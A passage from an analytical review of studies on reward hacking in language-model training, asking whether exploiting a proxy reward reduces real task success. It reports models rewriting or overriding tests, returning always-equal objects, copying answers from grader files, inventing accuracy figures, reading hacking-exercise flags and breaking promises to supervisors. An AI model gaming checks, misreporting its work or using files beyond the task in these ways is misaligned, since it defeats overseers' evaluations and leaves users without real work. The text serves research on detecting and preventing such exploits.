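In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 fine-tuning examples and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them cheats. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time at all three proportions, but took longer to reach that rate when fewer of the examples were cheats. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19 percent of the time when 5 percent of the examples were cheats, and around 50 percent of the time at the two higher proportions. This fits the account of probability moving between rewarded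 approaches, since an exploit has to occur before training can reinforce it.

The models also exploited the files differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to accept anything, which requires no arithmetic. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples of cheating, changed the target to a number it could reach. In the published examples, both models are given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, which can be reached with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. The 3B model tries a few sums, gets 175 and makes that the target. The 7B model reports that it cannot find an answer and overrides the test.

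Khalifa and colleagues conclude that hacking is a competing behaviour that "displaces genuine reasoning" under enough optimisation pressure. In support of this, the true reward fell when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat. In the two models that learned to cheat without fine-tuning, it only stopped rising, which is weaker evidence. Those two may have cheated mainly on puzzles they could not solve, or stopped learning because cheating already earned full reward. Under either explanation, they need not have given up solutions they would otherwise have found.

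The team also ran a clean-training control for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeating the same reinforcement learning. Exploitation stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78. In the contaminated run, 96.3 percent of attempts were exploits, so at most 3.7 percent could have succeeded. Because the loophole and the proxy reward were identical in both runs, the small number of cheating examples must have caused the model to lose nearly all of its possible successes.

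Suppressing exploitation did not always restore task success. When the team added a strict instruction not to tamper with the test, cheating fell below 20 percent, but the true reward dropped to zero. A milder instruction left it near 40 percent. Penalising detected cheats reduced exploitation and let the true reward recover. The failures under the strict instruction show that a low success rate in this environment can have causes other than exploits.

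### CHERRL

Countdown-Code has an exact true reward because its task is arithmetic. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sought similar control over open-ended tasks with a system called CHERRL. One judge scores a response against a rubric. Another looks only for a particular feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The proxy reward is

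clean score + 0.5 × bonus.

A response with a clean score of 0.6 therefore earns 1.1 if it has the feature. The clean score, which serves as the gold reward, comes from a language model and may have its own biases. But when two team members graded a sample of responses, their grades differed from the clean score by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team tested four features: particular words, a fixed format, a warm or blessing tone, and praise for the response itself. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, separately on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, giving eight settings in total.

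#### When exploitation begins

Wang, Hao and colleagues identified when exploitation began using two measures, both averaged over five training steps: the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the shortcut. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where both measures were above their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15 to 30 percent, and used the starting step that came up most often.

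They compared these starting points with an *odds ratio*, which measures whether a shortcut tends to accompany success. They calculated it over the first 60 training steps and counted a response as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5. If 20 percent of successful responses contain the shortcut, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If 30 percent of unsuccessful ones do, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The odds ratio is then 0.25/0.43, or 0.58. A value below 1 means the shortcut is more common in failures.

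| Dataset | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, the more closely a shortcut correlated with success, the earlier it appeared. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a shortcut along with the good responses that contain it, even before the bonus has much effect. With only three runs per dataset, this order would appear in both datasets by chance one time in 36. The 60-step window ends just before exploitation of the tone bonus begins, so it may already include some of the growth it is meant to predict.

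The model did not exploit the proxy in the other two settings, a tone bonus on VerInstruct and a format bonus on HealthBench. The proxy reward and the clean score stayed close together throughout training. The team thinks the rewarded features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover in the available time. A model will therefore not necessarily exploit an error in the proxy within a given run, though longer training might have changed the result.

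#### Two baselines, two verdicts

The team then tested each exploiting model on HealthBench or IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, depending on what the model had been trained on. In each case they also tested the starting model and a model trained with only the clean score.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Compared with start | Compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Starting model | 42.8 | – | −4.6 |
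| HealthBench | Clean training | 47.4 | +4.6 | – |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 44.4 | +1.6 | −3.0 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 43.2 | +0.4 | −4.2 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 36.1 | −6.7 | −11.3 |
| IFBench | Starting model | 31.7 | – | −1.6 |
| IFBench | Clean training | 33.3 | +1.6 | – |
| IFBench | Particular words | 27.3 | −4.4 | −6.0 |
| IFBench | Format | 27.3 | −4.4 | −6.0 |
| IFBench | Self-praise | 23.7 | −8.0 | −9.6 |

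On HealthBench, the model that learned to use particular words scored 44.4, which is 1.6 points above the starting model but 3.0 below the cleanly trained model. The tone model also scored between the two, though its gain of 0.4 over the starting model is small enough to be chance. The self-praise model scored below both.

Every exploiting model scored below the starting model on IFBench. Clean training had raised the IFBench score by only 1.6 points, so there was less improvement to offset any damage. The shortcuts may also have broken instructions directly. For example, adding a sentence that declares every requirement met could put a response over its word limit.

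Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio on both datasets and did the most damage on both. This resembles the arithmetic results, in which rewarding a habit that accompanied wrong answers was worse than rewarding one that accompanied correct answers. Self-praise was also the shortcut that took longest to appear.

Some of the drops in these models' scores did not come from exploitation. Clean training on VerInstruct lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, from 10.3 to 8.5, while the self-praise model scored 10.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the language model grading Arena-Hard gives higher scores for some of the habits that the shortcuts encourage. If so, the benchmark would not be an independent check on those shortcuts.

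### Whether other improvements make up the loss

The argument that exploitation must reduce task success holds only if success among the remaining attempts does not rise enough to replace the successes lost to exploitation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met this condition in Countdown-Code because only 3.7 percent of its attempts were not exploits, too few to replace the lost successes even if every one of them had solved its puzzle.

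Exploitation left more room for success in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that learned to change the target. Its final exploit rate was about 61 percent, so up to 39 percent of its attempts could still succeed. Its true reward levelled off without falling, so the argument fails for this model when the starting policy is the baseline. The model may have improved on some puzzles while giving up on others, or it may have cheated only where it would have failed anyway. Khalifa and colleagues do not report how the starting model did on the puzzles where the trained one cheated, which would distinguish these possibilities. They also have no control with locked tests for this model. The six models that never learned to cheat cannot serve as that control, because they differ from it in much more than whether they cheated.

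In CHERRL, whether exploitation reduced task success depends on the baseline. The HealthBench models that learned to use particular words or a warm tone finished at or slightly above the starting model, but below the models from clean training. The other four exploiting models finished below both. These scores are averages over all responses, so they do not show whether the responses with shortcuts became worse or the model learned less across all responses.

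In both studies, exploitation left every model that had a clean-training control less successful than that control, but not always worse than before training. The evidence covers models of at most 8 billion parameters. Khalifa and colleagues report no repeated runs, and CHERRL's main comparisons use one model and one run per setting. The collapse in Countdown-Code is far too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain easily, but such variation could explain a difference of a point or two on HealthBench.

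## Whether the ability survives when task success falls

The Countdown-Code model that exploited the test in 96.3 percent of its attempts solved almost no puzzles, but it may still have been able to do the arithmetic. If so, a new prompt or a locked test file might get it to solve puzzles again. If the model had lost the ability, a developer would have to teach it the arithmetic again.

### Testing for a lost ability

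One way to test whether a model still has the ability is to remove the exploit. If a programming model starts fixing bugs again once the developer locks the test files, it never lost the ability. If it still fails, the cause is less clear, because the model may still be trying the exploit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that a small model trained with the answer hidden in the prompt failed when they removed the answer. It may have forgotten how to solve such problems, never have known, or still have been trying to copy a number from the prompt.

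Another test is to change the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models on Countdown-Code with an extra sentence in the prompt about making the test pass, and both exploited the loophole nearly every time. When the team deleted the sentence, exploitation almost vanished, but the models may not have gone back to solving puzzles. The strict instruction against tampering had also suppressed cheating, yet the true reward stayed at zero. The tester therefore has to count successes as well as exploits.

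If a model often fails to give an answer, we can measure its accuracy on only the attempts where it does. This accuracy is easy to misread when the model chooses which questions to answer. Suppose it first answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and later answers only the ten easiest and gets nine right. Its accuracy has risen from 60 to 90 percent, but we don't know how it would now do on the other 90 questions.

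Brief retraining can also reveal an ability that prompts don't bring out. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one set of facts and then a second set, after which it did badly on the first. The researchers retrained it on half of the first set for a single pass and tested it on the other half. Since the retraining data did not contain the tested facts, a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. Instead, accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent when they retrained it early in its training on the second set, and to 96 percent when they did so at the end.

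The method is harder to apply to a skill. Practice on some programming problems can teach a model to solve others, so a recovery may be new learning. A recovery much faster than the original learning is better evidence that the ability survived.

If a model passes any of these tests, it has the ability, at least for the tasks it solved. Failure is weaker evidence, because another prompt might have worked. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge is lost or only hidden.

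### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to sound like a lawyer. The proxy reward depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in a response, not on whether the response was correct. The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems, and they prompted the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". A response containing only that line would have earned about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training earned about 1.0.

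On 320 questions the model had not trained on, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. A question without a properly formatted answer counts as wrong, so overall accuracy is the share of questions answered in the proper format times the accuracy on those answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
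| Overall accuracy (the product) | 0.500 | 0.072 |

If the model had answered less often but had been as accurate as before when it did answer, its overall accuracy would have been 0.109 × 0.556, or 0.061. The missing answers are therefore enough to explain the whole decline. Sahoo and Shenk, with good reason, see only weak support for the conclusion that the model kept or even improved its legal ability and merely stopped committing to an answer.

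The trained model gave only about 35 answers, of which 23 were correct. The 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 49 to 79 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell instead, from 54.2 percent to 20 percent. That result is even less reliable, since the trained model answered only five of those questions and got one right.

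The answered questions were also unevenly spread, with 18 of the 35 answers coming from two of the 16 tasks, according to the results for each task. One of the two was about consumer contracts and the other about whether a court had overruled an earlier decision. Weighting the starting model's accuracy by the same mix of tasks gives about 59 percent instead of 55.6 percent. The apparent improvement then shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, which amounts to two or three correct answers.

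Even the starting model did little better than guessing when it answered, so it had little ability for training to destroy. A model that began at 90 percent accuracy would have been a clearer test.

Many responses may also have lacked an answer because they reached the length limit first. Sahoo and Shenk limited responses to 256 tokens (words and word fragments), and the prompt required the answer to come last. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, and the average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over the second half. Running the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it eventually answers, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this to future work.

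Either way, exploiting the proxy reduced task success, because a user who gets no answer to a legal question has not been helped. But if the limit cut the answers off, changing one setting might restore most of the lost success without retraining.

### A programming model that recognises wrong solutions

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts to exploit its reward. They call the combination of three abilities PRIME, after the title's initials: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and working out how to exploit any difference between the two.

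The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which learned to solve competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. For example, a program could pass every comparison with the expected answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The gold reward came from a complete test suite.

The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share of attempts that passed the proxy but failed the gold tests approached 0.65.

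Over the same period, the model became more likely to recognise that exploits do not solve the task. Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed it a fixed set of solutions that passed the proxy and failed the gold tests. The share that the model treated as correct in its reasoning fell from 82 percent at step 40 to 14 percent by step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11 to 74 percent. In one example, when asked to sort a list, the model used Python's built-in sorting function at step 20. At step 140 it submitted the always-equal object and noted that this did not solve the problem, adding, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

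A general loss of understanding would not easily explain this. However, recognising a wrong program is easier than writing a correct one. The percentages were also calculated only from wrong solutions, so a model that had become more likely to judge any solution wrong would have produced the same trend.

Tests without an evaluator give more direct evidence. In these, the exploiting model's coding accuracy was 0.61, five times its final gold pass rate, so it could evidently still program. The two sets of problems may not have been equally hard, though. Beigi and colleagues also give no corresponding figure for the starting model, so we cannot tell whether 0.61 is a gain or a loss.

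In another experiment, the team tried to suppress the exploits by removing patterns of internal activity associated with the three PRIME abilities. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, and accuracy without an evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. But ordinary failures increased, so the model did not simply solve the problems it would otherwise have exploited. It may have been unable to solve them, or the intervention may have interfered with its attempts.

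#### Changing the reward

Beigi and colleagues also copied the model at about step 180, when 40 percent of its attempts were exploits, and continued training the copy on the gold reward. The exploit rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, and the share of attempts that passed both sets of tests recovered toward 49 percent.

The model could therefore still learn the task, and it may never have lost the ability to do it. The speed of the recovery doesn't show which, because training on the gold reward lasted 80 steps and the gold pass rate had originally taken about 100 steps to peak, so the model could have relearned the task. Recovery within a few steps would have been stronger evidence that it had kept the ability. The copy was also taken before exploits reached their highest rate, so it probably still solved some problems honestly.

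When the team brought back the faulty proxy after those 80 steps, exploitation returned to 25 percent of attempts in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to become established the first time. Training on an accurate reward had stopped the model from exploiting the tests but had not removed its ability to do so. The distinction between losing an ability and not using it therefore applies to exploits too.

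### Removing the exploit and keeping the skill

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a way to separate exploitation from improvement at the task. If both depended on the same changes to a model, any method that prevented one would also prevent the other. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each response could include its own version of the test function, and the grader gave full reward if that function ran without an error.

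The team theorises that a language model has a default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. They trained the model with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) describing it as an expert Python programmer. Their regulariser added a KL penalty on changes to the model's responses without a system prompt. The model could then change its behaviour as a programmer more freely than its default behaviour.

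They compared this with training without a penalty and training with an ordinary KL penalty on responses under the programmer prompt itself. The table averages their results over four system prompts, including one that forbade reward hacking. An exploit here means a wrong solution paired with a test function that passes it.

| Training | Correct solutions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 0% |
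| No penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Persona regulariser | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The model trained without a penalty exploited the grader in half of its attempts but still solved slightly more problems than the starting model. The regulariser nearly eliminated the exploits and preserved the improvement. The ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the exploits, but most of the improvement was lost. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, but the ordinary one restricted the model's learning more because it penalised changes in the responses that training was meant to improve.

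With the regulariser, exploitation stayed rare even under the programmer prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit so uncommon that it was unlikely to be discovered and reinforced during training. Even a penalty weight of 0.01 kept exploits at or below 0.7 percent under these prompts, while much larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

The improvement is small. Accuracy was measured on 150 test problems, so four percentage points amount to six problems, and results varied by several points between the three training runs. Zhao and colleagues also had no control with a sound grader, which might have produced a larger improvement. Still, their results show that a model can exploit its reward half the time without a measurable loss of ability, and that an anti-exploit measure can itself lower performance.

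Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, separated the skill from the exploit within a single model. They added two sets of new parameters to Qwen3-8B and trained it on Countdown-Code. When a monitor flagged an attempt as an exploit, training updated only the first set. Otherwise, it updated both. After training, the team deleted the first set.

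Before the deletion, the model disabled the test in up to 38 percent of its attempts. Afterwards it almost never exploited the task in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before reinforcement learning. The team measured this improvement on a version of the puzzles without any files to edit, so the exploits could not have contributed. The model had become better at solving the puzzles while it was also learning to cheat on them.

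### Evidence that models lose ability

When Ward and colleagues trained the same model without any intervention, however, two of the three runs collapsed, and success on the puzzles without editable files fell far below its level before reinforcement learning. The model could not use the exploit on these puzzles, so the drop is stronger evidence of lost ability than a low score with the exploit available would be.

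The damage also appeared on other programming tasks. The success rate fell from 60.5 to 44.6 percent on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and the average share of hidden tests passed fell from 28.7 to 19.5 percent on LeetCode problems. These figures are harder to interpret because both sets had editable or visible tests, which the model exploited in about 29 percent of attempts on HumanEval and 63 percent on LeetCode. It may therefore have cheated on problems it could still have solved.

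An unsuitable learning rate, which controls the size of each update, can also make a model collapse, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. Ward and colleagues used the same learning rate in runs that penalised the exploits the monitor detected, and those runs finished at 70.7 percent on HumanEval, above the starting model.

The loss did not occur when the exploit could not work on half of the training puzzles. For these puzzles, the prompt said the test file was read-only, and the reward ignored any changes to it. The model trained without an intervention did about as well as the others on puzzles without editable files. It had still earned reward for arithmetic on half of its training puzzles, even if it cheated on the rest.

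This protection works only if the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In another experiment, a model with 135 million parameters could earn reward on some prompts by copying a list instead of sorting it. When the difference between the prompts was too subtle, the model copied the list on every prompt and never learned to sort, so this was not a case of losing an ability it already had.

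In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on medium and hard LeetCode problems, once with tests that the models could replace and once, for a clean comparison, with locked tests. They then evaluated all the models on new problems with locked tests.

| Model | Tests during training | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Replaceable | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
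| Phi-4-mini | Locked | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Replaceable | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Locked | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

Phi-4-mini solved less than a tenth as many LeetCode problems after training with replaceable tests. Its scores on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, were only about 16 and 8 percent lower than after clean training. It still solved over half of HumanEval, so it had not forgotten how to program. The much larger drop on LeetCode could mean that it lost the skills those harder problems require. It may instead have learned to write a careless solution and a fake test for any problem in the LeetCode format, and kept doing so when the fake test was useless.

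Wu and Tang do not report the starting models' scores, so we cannot tell how much of the gap was lost ability and how much was missed improvement. Much of the LeetCode gap may be missed improvement. Early in training, both models tried to replace the tests, failed, and turned to solving the problems, but they got so little reward that they went back to replacing the tests, this time successfully. When Wu and Tang used easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini received enough reward for correct solutions to keep solving the problems.

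The models in both studies failed more often even when the exploit was impossible, as we would expect if exploitation had damaged their abilities. But neither team retrained the affected models on a sound reward, whereas Beigi and colleagues did so and found that honest solutions returned.

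## Exploitation that leaves task success unchanged

The argument that exploitation must reduce task success holds only if exploited attempts fail and honest attempts at the same tasks would often have succeeded. Gomez's test-editing runs are evidence against the first condition, but only where checkers are defective. Stronger counterexamples come from tasks where honest work would have earned full credit.

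### Correct runs that contain an exploit

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark consists of such tasks. It covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each agent gets a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes, and its instructions don't mention testing or monitoring. The benchmark has four families of six-step tasks: building a data pipeline that trains a small predictive model, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files.

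Two separate procedures score each run. A grader outside the agent's environment checks correctness by recomputing the expected result and comparing it with the agent's submission. A program checks for exploitation by comparing the record of the agent's commands and file accesses against fixed rules, which cover actions such as reading answers from files that are not part of the task, tampering with the grading code, and faking or skipping a required step.

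In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log and list the IDs of all requests that match certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file that the grader used internally, and copied the finished list of IDs from it in two commands. The IDs were right, so the run counted as both correct and exploitative. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, the same agent solved the task honestly. In this case an honest attempt would have succeeded, as the argument assumes, but the exploit also succeeded, so it did not reduce task success.

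In other exploits in the benchmark, the model cheated instead of doing the work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, asked to train and evaluate a predictive model, read the script that checked submissions and found that it never opened the model file. It then submitted invented but plausible accuracy figures with an empty file. Faked or skipped steps like these accounted for 31 percent of all exploits, and answers taken from neighbouring files accounted for 24 percent.

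The table shows seven of the 13 models. The harder tasks had the same loopholes as the standard ones but required more honest work.

| Model | Task success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
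| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Across all 13 models, those that exploited more did not succeed less on standard tasks. The correlation between exploitation rate and success rate is +0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The models also differ in general ability, so this comparison can't show how exploitation affected any one model's success. The totals also don't show how many exploitative runs were correct. For example, o3 failed 12.1 percent of the time and exploited 11.8 percent of the time, so its exploitative runs could all have failed or all have succeeded.

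The reported exploit rates are probably underestimates. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small could contain none even if 5 percent of unflagged runs had exploits, which would be as many as the rules caught on average.

### Whether a copied answer is a success

Someone who needed the request IDs to trace a fault would have had the right ones sooner. In an ordinary company, an index stored next to the logs would be a sensible place to look. One agent in the benchmark gave this reason for opening the folder, noting that it would be much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs. On this view, the copied list is a success because the task was to produce the list.

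The opposing view is that nobody needed these particular IDs. The log was generated to test whether the agent could find such IDs itself. The next log will not come with an answer file, so the copied list is no evidence that the agent can do the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues took this position when they counted copied answers to mathematics problems as failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly notes that, in capability evaluations, a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment.

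Both views are reasonable, and which one applies depends on whether the output is valuable in itself or only as proof that someone did the work. Hacking exercises are a clear case of the second kind, because the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, that is worthless except as evidence of the break-in. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 such exercises. Under ordinary instructions they passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions and others had read the flag from the testing system's files, and few people would call those passes successes.

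A correct output can also fall short if the user asked for more than correctness, such as speed. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a 2025 analysis of a benchmark for making code run faster, found that 18 percent of attempts used an exploit and still passed the correctness tests. Some of these programs stored the results of earlier calls or were tailored to the test inputs, which made them look faster than they were.

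The o3 run succeeded if we judge only the list it produced, which refutes the claim that every attempt that exploits the proxy fails. But the success depended on the index file being present and correct. If the index had been out of date, the agent would have copied its errors too.

### Blocking the exploits

Thaman also ran the benchmark after *hardening* it, which means changing the environment so that known exploits no longer work. The changes removed unnecessary files, protected the grading code, randomised intermediate results and verified that the agent had carried out each step. Protecting the grading code was the most effective single change and lowered the exploit rate from 6.5 to 3.8 percent. All the changes together lowered it to 0.8 percent, while task success fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

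Blocking exploits raises task success only if honest attempts would have succeeded more often than the exploits did. Hardening removed exploits from 5.7 percent of attempts. If all those exploits had failed, and honest attempts in their place had succeeded at the average rate of 83 percent, hardening would have raised task success by 5.7 × 0.83, or 4.7 points. Task success instead fell by 0.4 points. The benchmark's sample sizes imply about 3,500 runs in each condition, which gives a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points either way, so a gain of 4.7 points is well outside the margin.

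At least one of the two assumptions therefore seems to be wrong for a good part of these exploits. Many of them may have produced correct results, as in the log task, or occurred where the agent would have failed anyway. Alternatively, hardening may have made honest work slightly harder. It included stricter formatting rules for submissions, and if those rules turned a few honest successes into failures, they could have hidden a gain of the same size.

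The conclusion also depends on whether copied answers count as successes. If every exploitative run counts as a failure, the success rate was between 76.7 and 83.2 percent before hardening, depending on how many of those runs the grader had marked correct, and between 82.0 and 82.8 percent after hardening. Hardening could then have raised success by as much as six points.

Exploits were too rare in this experiment to affect success much. Even if every exploit had replaced a run that would otherwise have succeeded, they could have lowered the average success rate by only 6.5 points, and some models had no exploits. The 6.5 percent baseline exploit rate is higher than the 4.6 percent average of the models' individual rates, and Thaman does not explain the difference. Blocking cheating could change results much more where it is as common as in the hacking exercises.

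Hardening a test also cannot reveal harm done in training, because the same finished models were tested on both versions of the benchmark. If a model had exploited faulty rewards during training and so never learned to search a log properly, it would do badly on both versions, and the comparison would show no difference. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the loophole was available while the model was learning, and exploits replaced nearly all of the solutions. The hardening result is good evidence that exploits during the test barely reduced these models' task success, but it doesn't show what an exploitable reward does to a model during training.

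### Tasks with no honest success to lose

Exploitation cannot reduce task success when honest success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so a model's pass rate on them is its cheating rate. That rate could rise from 0 to 100 percent without reducing the number of honest passes, which is always zero.

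Passing the tests can differ from succeeding at the task. Suppose the instructions ask for a function that rounds prices down, but a mistaken test checks that it rounds them up. If the model edits the test, the user still gets a working function, but if it makes the function round up, it fails a task it could have done correctly, even though it could not have passed the test honestly. So we can't tell from a high cheating rate on impossible tests alone whether the cheating did any harm.

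Most real tasks are possible but difficult. On such tasks, whether exploits displace successes depends on where the model uses them. Thaman's harder tasks had up to ten times as much data as the standard ones, tighter limits on time and memory, and more misleading files. A successful honest run typically took 23 commands, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. The loopholes stayed the same, but all 13 models exploited them more often, and the average rate doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

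The increase was small for the models that had exploited least. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, which could be chance, but chance is much less likely to explain why the rate rose in all 13 models. Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive when they are simpler than the honest solution, and that the training that normally suppresses them works less well past a certain level of difficulty.

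Exploits reduce task success less when they are concentrated on tasks that the model would probably fail anyway. Suppose honest attempts succeed 85 percent of the time on standard tasks and 40 percent on hard ones, and every exploit fails. An exploit rate of 4.6 percent on the standard tasks then lowers the success rate by 0.046 × 85, or 3.9 percentage points. Twice that exploit rate on the hard tasks, 9.2 percent, lowers it by 0.092 × 40, or 3.7 points.

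This calculation assumes that exploits are spread evenly across the tasks in each set. But harder tasks also take more work to solve without an exploit, so a model may use one on a task it could have finished with another ten commands. The average rates on easy and hard tasks don't show how often that happened.

Agents also exploited more when they could not check their own work. Thaman linked steps into chains of up to seven, with each step needing the results of the one before. The exploit rate was low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges on data the agent cannot see. In earlier steps, an agent can test its results and be fairly confident that honest work will pass. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce a steady rise rather than a jump.

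Most of the exploits in these chains were the kind that reduces task success. The most common was inventing an intermediate file instead of computing it. The grader recomputed those files and rejected any that did not match, so an agent that invented one would fail the chain even if it could have done the step properly. An exploit is less likely to replace a success when the task is hard, but an agent that exploits only because it doubts its own work may still lose a success it would otherwise have had.

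### Gains in appearance alone

An exploit that only changes how the output is worded can leave task success unchanged. Wahi describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings. A language model judged whether each explanation matched the expected reasoning, and an automated process revised the system's prompt to improve its scores. One revision, which adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent but did not change precision, the share of reported defects that were real.

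The proxy rose by 57 points, but the work was no more precise than before. The process changed only the prompt, not the model's weights, so the model could not have lost any ability. Using different words also took little space or effort away from the search for defects, unlike the long, padded answers that rubric-trained models learned to write.

However, task success can fall even when precision stays the same. Suppose the system first reports 50 defects, of which 40 are real, and later reports 10, of which 8 are real. Precision is 80 percent both times, but the system now misses 32 defects that it used to find. A fuller check would also measure *recall*, the share of all real defects that the system reports.

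Revising a prompt can also do damage. In a separate incident that Wahi recounts, corrupted labels led the process to delete correct compliance rules from the prompt, because the score penalised the system for following them. Both revisions looked like improvements by the score that the process was using. A system can satisfy a preference for certain words without changing how it does the task, but it can't satisfy a score that is wrong about which rules are correct without changing the work itself.

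Human judges can be misled in the same way, and their approval can rise without answers becoming more correct. The theory of beneficial errors shows that an error in the reward can even help a model learn, but the new prompt in this case brought no measured improvement.

### Exploitation and capability during training

A model may become both better at its tasks and more inclined to exploit its rewards during the same training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research looked for this trend in OpenAI's o3. They examined versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

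They measured *reward-seeking*, which they define as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that cares about the grade behaves the same way as one that cares about the developer's intentions. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well either, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise it as a test.

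The team therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of each saved version on invented documents with opposite claims. In one experiment, the documents for one copy implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the documents for the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

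| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made honesty more prominent in general and lowered most of the rates, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The gap grew almost fivefold. The late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and nearly always broke it when it believed the opposite.

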